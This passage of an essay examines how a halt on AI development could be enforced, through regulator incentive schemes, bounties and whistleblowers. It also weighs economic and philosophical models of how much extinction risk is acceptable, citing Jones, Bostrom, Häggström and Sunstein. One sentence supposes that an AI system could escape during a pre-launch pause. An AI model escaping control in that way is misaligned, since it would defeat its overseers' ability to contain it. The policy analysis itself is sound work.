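The middle row matters most. Good tests lead developers to work safely, so a regulator on a bounty, like Polinsky's bounty hunters, has nobody to catch and loses the whole cost of the tests. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the regulator collects it only when it catches someone. Regulators stop investing in tests, and developers go back to skipping precautions. Vigilant pay rewards the regulator when nothing goes wrong in the market, so investing is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the cost of the tests.

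Vigilant pay doesn't work perfectly even in the model. In the top row, a regulator earns most by doing nothing while developers behave well, so some regulators become complacent and unsafe work returns. In the bottom row, regulators don't invest because they would probably lose the payment anyway. Bova and colleagues consider this an advantage because it stops regulators from holding back developers when the risk is low and speed is valuable. But it is a defect in a policy meant to halt development, because regulators would give up on the most determined developers. A payment above about 2.8 units would make the tests worthwhile in that case too, and Bova and colleagues accept that larger payments are justified when AI could do great harm to outsiders.

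They also compared this market with a government agency that has equally good tests. Unlike the market, the agency deterred all the unsafe work that society would want to prevent. They still favoured the market, because the agency also punished far more risk-taking that society would have preferred to allow. Someone who wanted a halt could draw the opposite conclusion from this. However, the model assumes that the agency always invests in good tests, so it compares imperfect private regulators with an ideal public one.

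The result applies less well to employees than to professional bounty hunters. An engineer who comes across an illegal training run has spent nothing looking for it, and the company can't tell in advance which employees would report it. So rewards for insiders can keep working after professionals have stopped hunting for bounties.

Bova and colleagues give two further reasons to avoid bounties. Regulators might invent or exaggerate violations, especially when developers commit few real ones. Treating developers as opponents could also alienate the people inside AI companies who care most about safety. Vigilant pay requires the government to be able to discover what a regulator missed. In Gujarat, engineers did this by repeating a fifth of the auditors' readings. Officials could likewise repeat some tests of AI models and check a sample of chip records. Taking back the fee would be pointless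 if they learned of a missed violation only when it caused a catastrophe.

### Combining an agency with rewards

An agency and a bounty system have partly different weaknesses, so a hybrid could use each to check the other. Salaried inspectors would keep watching even when they found no violations. The agency would assign private auditors to companies at random and pay them under the "vigilant" incentives described by Bova and colleagues. Insiders could claim a large reward for original evidence, as fraud whistleblowers in the United States can, and officials would screen their reports before accusing anyone.

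Screening protects innocent researchers, but it also lets a captured agency suppress a report about a company it favours. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers can usually continue a lawsuit that the government declines to join. An AI law could give insiders the same right, perhaps in a closed court if the evidence would help someone build a dangerous model. Secret military projects would remain the hardest case, because the government could refuse to let the court see the evidence.

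The hybrid is the most promising of the three for enforcing a halt, mainly because it doesn't depend on a steady supply of convictions or on the honesty of a single office. It is also the most complicated, and no government has tried it on AI. The table shows how each arrangement would probably fail. It lists two kinds of error, wrongful punishment (which includes blocking harmless work) and missed violations.

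| | Agency | Bounty system | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paid for what | Officials get a salary whether or not they catch anyone | Accusers get part of the fine after a conviction | Inspectors get a salary, auditors lose their fee if they miss a violation, and insiders get a reward for new evidence |
| Likeliest abuse | Exempting favoured or military projects, and punishing political opponents | Taking hush money, bringing weak cases, and waiting for an offence to finish | Burying reports about favoured companies |
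| Error it favours | Wrongful punishment of visible products, and missed violations in exempt projects | Wrongful punishment when rewards are large, and missed violations once hunters leave | Missed violations, because officials screen accusations |
| How reversible it is | Officials can lift an order in days, but can't undo what exempt projects learned | Legislators can end the rewards and courts can refund fines, but neither can restore a ruined career | Legislators can change each payment separately, and emergency orders lapse unless a judge renews them |

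## How far can the size of the catastrophe justify a flawed policy?

However a government enforces a halt, it will miss some violations and punish some innocent people. Supporters of a halt often answer that extinction would be so terrible that these faults hardly matter. In the net-value formula, that means giving a very large value to *L*, the loss if the catastrophe happens. But researchers who have modelled how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the benefits of AI have reached answers from under 2 per cent to about 97 per cent.

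### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked when faster growth would be worth a chance of everyone dying. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it.

Jones starts from a common estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. If another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them relative to life, so this ratio rises, and they should stop AI development once it reaches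 ten.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people get richer. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society shouldn't start at all. Jones says these yearly risks are "completely made up".

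A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings if all goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10 per cent a year, and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

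With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because the model puts a ceiling on the benefit of wealth and people are already close to it. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the model puts no ceiling on the value of extra years. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

These figures all compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while researchers lower the risk. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code behind the results on pauses, and the corrected results include some cases in which a pause is best.

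### What a lower risk is worth

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies would develop AI anyway and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. At the usual US government value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000).

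The baseline case has a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67 per cent. That spending is roughly four times the share of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent. If people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, the best share rises to 29.5 per cent.

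Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1 per cent would be too small to justify any spending.

These prices also limit how much a halt can cost and still be worthwhile. Suppose a ban slows growth by 1 percentage point a year for ten years, after which income returns to its old path. Without discounting, each person loses about 55 per cent of a year's output, or $47,000. A ban designed to cut the risk by 1 point would still be barely worthwhile if evasion undid half of that cut. But if income stayed 10 per cent below its old path for another 30 years, the loss would be about $300,000 per person, and the ban would have to cut the risk by a net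 3 points.

A flawed policy can therefore pass the test even if *L* counts only people now alive, provided it doesn't cost too much. Jones assumes that extra spending never raises the risk, so the model can't show whether a policy would backfire.

### Now or never, for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, so his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) surprised many readers. Bostrom considered only the interests of people now alive and found that they might gain from accepting very large risks. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing and disease.

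In the simplest case, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk *x* below about 97 per cent. At 90 per cent, people would have an average of 140 years left. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33 per cent.

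The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse. It comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and the calculation behind it treats a life of 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as one of 40 years, though Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long.

### How long to wait

The fuller models support much more caution than the simple case because they allow people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting also does harm, because people die in the meantime. The table applies Bostrom's formula to a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

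| Wait before launch | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Average years left to people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 810 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 430 |

The best wait is 9.4 years. Waiting 50 years makes the launch almost safe, but most of the people it was supposed to help have died by then. If the risk started at 20 per cent, the best wait would be eight months, and at 5 per cent the best choice would be to launch at once.

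Bostrom then also assumes that people somewhat prefer benefits that come sooner, would have a better quality of life after the launch, and dislike gambling with their lives. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the best wait becomes about a year when the risk starts at 20 per cent, eight years when it starts at 50, and 14 years when it starts at 95. Faster progress shortens long waits because researchers finish sooner. Very slow progress often shortens them too, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If there is no progress and the risk is 80 per cent or more, it is best never to launch.

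The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI, because researchers can then study the real system. His slogan for building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. If developers could also build AGI sooner, it would be best to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by five years.

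That is an argument against halting development today, but it assumes researchers can study AGI safely before its launch. If the system could escape during the pause, or a spy could steal it, reaching AGI quickly would bring the danger forward. The scenario also assumes a burst of safety progress, with researchers cutting the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, and nobody knows whether they could.

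Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, partly because a badly made pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A national security exemption could move the work into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny. A temporary pause could also become permanent, since the officials in charge will seldom be very old or very ill and so may always have a reason to wait a little longer.

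He finds it more attractive for a company with a clear lead to use some of that lead to pause and work on safety. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. It is likely to be short, because the leading companies are only months apart.

### Häggström's objections

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long written about the dangers of AI, found the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that it leaves out everyone who might live in the future and misrepresents people alive today. He thought most of them would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. The paper also doesn't mention consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people.

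Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he was working out what one moral view implies, without claiming that the view is correct, and that a patient who has the final say on surgery may still want to know the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a patient accepts a risk on their own behalf, whereas an AI company would accept one for billions of other people. Bostrom could reply that a halt raises the same difficulty, since a dying person who might have been saved by AI hasn't consented to the delay either.

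A commenter in the same discussion asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. By that logic, since they too were all going to die, they should have gambled humanity's future on a very slim chance of immortality. If they had, people alive today might never have existed.

### Counting future generations

Including future people can make the best wait much longer. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, if other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year until a safe superintelligence removed them, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years instead of nine. This would raise the chance of survival from 81 per cent to 95 per cent. If the other dangers were ten times as great, the best wait would be about 17 years.

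Jones's growth models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a reason to treat extinction as worse. People who die may leave children behind, which partly makes up for the loss from the family's point of view, but extinction leaves no children. The paper adds that people who come to believe extinction is likely may care less about the future, and so be less willing to pay for prevention, unless they expect it to work.

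Yet giving more weight to the future can also justify taking more risk. Jones calculated the effect with γ at 2, assuming AI would deliver infinite consumption. If AI didn't lengthen lives, the extra weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30.4 per cent to 91.2 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too.

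This is a reason to build safe AI eventually, but a poor reason to hurry. The model doesn't include the option of waiting, so rejecting AI today means that nobody ever gets the longer lives. If society could wait 50 years for a safer system, nearly all of those future generations would still benefit.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If future people count fully, *L* can become so large that almost any policy seems worthwhile. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 argument that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The figure assumes that at least 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, and a millionth of a percent of that is 100 million lives.

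By this reasoning, a government could justify bankrupting thousands of harmless programmers for a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger with no weapon demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet still has positive expected value.

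One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. But a laboratory could then divide a dangerous project into a million steps, each with a risk too small to count. Another response is to put a ceiling on how much value a future can have, much as Jones does for consumption. That stops tiny probabilities from dominating, but it means that saving another billion lives counts for very little once enough people are already at stake. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous value also has strange consequences, so every answer may have implications that are hard to accept.

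A more practical objection to using this argument for AI policy is that nobody can estimate a policy's effect to a hundred-millionth. One of the bankrupt programmers might have gone on to make AI safer, so the policy could instead raise the risk by that amount. If raising and lowering the risk are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, however many future people there are.

Supporters of a halt can reply that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, found a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent for the risk of extinction from AI, depending on the wording. These estimates are opinions, but if the risk is anywhere near that level, the interests of people now alive are enough to justify expensive precautions. This reply supports a ban that would cut the risk by whole percentage points, but each harsh measure added to the ban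 still has to be worth the harm it does.

### A halt that leads to tyranny

Enforcing a worldwide halt could also create a different kind of catastrophe. Bostrom warns that governments might build a powerful system of control to enforce a pause, which could make the world more totalitarian. The economist Bryan Caplan made a broader version of this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He particularly feared that exaggerated warnings of doomsday would persuade people to accept a world government.

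Suppose a ban cuts the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points but raises the chance of a lasting tyranny by 2. If the tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, the ban still does as much good as a 4-point cut in extinction risk alone. But if it raises the chance of tyranny by more than 10 points, it does more harm than good, however high the stakes.

Governments have controlled nuclear material for decades without creating a global tyranny, and a ban on AI could begin with a few hundred large data centres. Without a ban, AI could also produce a tyranny by giving a small group the means to watch and overpower everyone else, so only the extra risk of tyranny that a ban adds counts against it. That extra risk could grow over time, because developers will need fewer chips to build a dangerous system as algorithms improve, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers.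 In Bostrom's extreme case, people could eventually build superintelligence on consumer hardware, beyond any government's control.

### When the worst case should decide

Some people avoid these calculations by choosing whichever policy has the least bad worst case, a rule known as maximin. Sunstein argued in *Maximin* (2020) that this is generally a terrible rule for regulators, because it would have them pay almost anything to remove a remote danger. He thought it could still make sense in four situations:

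- the worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely;
- it is unlikely, but so bad that an ordinary cost-benefit test would favour preventing it;
- very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones;
- officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

In the first two situations, a cost-benefit test would support the precaution anyway. The last two can justify precautions beyond what that test supports, but Sunstein warned that precautions may be extremely expensive or may prevent "miracles", meaning unlikely but enormous gains such as Bostrom's 1,400-year lives.

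An advocate of a halt could say that AI fits the last description, since experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely. Even then, maximin can't settle whether to impose a ban, because the worst outcome is extinction with or without one, as a secret project might build the dangerous system anyway. The advocate has to claim that a ban makes extinction less likely, which means estimating probabilities after all. Sunstein's conditions give better support to precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to create a new disaster, such as requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down.

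### Punishing innocent people

Many people think it is wrong to punish someone for something they didn't do, however much good it would achieve. In an example by the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, a sheriff can prevent deadly riots by framing an innocent man. Counting the lives saved seems to justify framing him, and McCloskey took this as evidence against deciding by such counts. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1958 that anyone who thought the execution of an innocent person was even open to discussion "shows a corrupt mind".

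This view doesn't rule out every policy that will punish some innocent people. Courts make mistakes, and a society that refused to risk any would have to abolish criminal punishment. A government can hold fair trials knowing that some verdicts will be wrong, while refusing to convict anyone it believes to be innocent. The proposal to fine anyone who is paid for AI-related work comes much closer to the sheriff's case if the law forbids only dangerous training and officials know that this coarse test also catches people who never did any. A law that banned all paid AI work would be far broader, but people could at least avoid punishment by obeying it.

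An absolute rule would forbid fining one innocent person even if that were the only way to save everyone alive, including the person fined. Some philosophers therefore think that moral limits hold in ordinary cases but no longer apply when enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends this view, and Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, left open whether people could violate those rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

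One objection to the threshold view is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the limit is a million lives, the government must protect an innocent person when 999,999 lives are at stake but may punish them when one more life is at stake. Defenders can reply that many reasonable distinctions have blurred edges, and that extinction would far exceed any plausible threshold.

Other philosophers doubt that high stakes weaken moral limits so easily. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that people should give great weight to the distant future. Their argument at first relied on a principle that moral limits tend to become insignificant when the stakes are very high. In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting that principle. A later version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument covers only cases in which no serious moral limit stands in the way.

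Even if there is a threshold above which the stakes justify punishing innocent people, only the extra safety gained by punishing them should count toward it, and that may be a small part of what the whole policy achieves. Suppose a ban enforced by careful trials cuts the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points and wrongly punishes ten people. Lowering the standard of proof would cut the risk by 3.1 points and wrongly punish 500. The lower standard would therefore punish 490 more innocent people for a further cut of 0.1 points.

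With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is equivalent to saving 8.2 million lives, which would pass most thresholds. The 0.1 is the weak part of the argument, because nobody can predict the effect of a ban that precisely. A lower standard of proof could even raise the risk by frightening away safety researchers. A government that wanted to cross the threshold would need good evidence that careful trials were letting dangerous projects continue and that looser ones would stop them. It should also choose penalties it can undo, such as fines rather than prison sentences.
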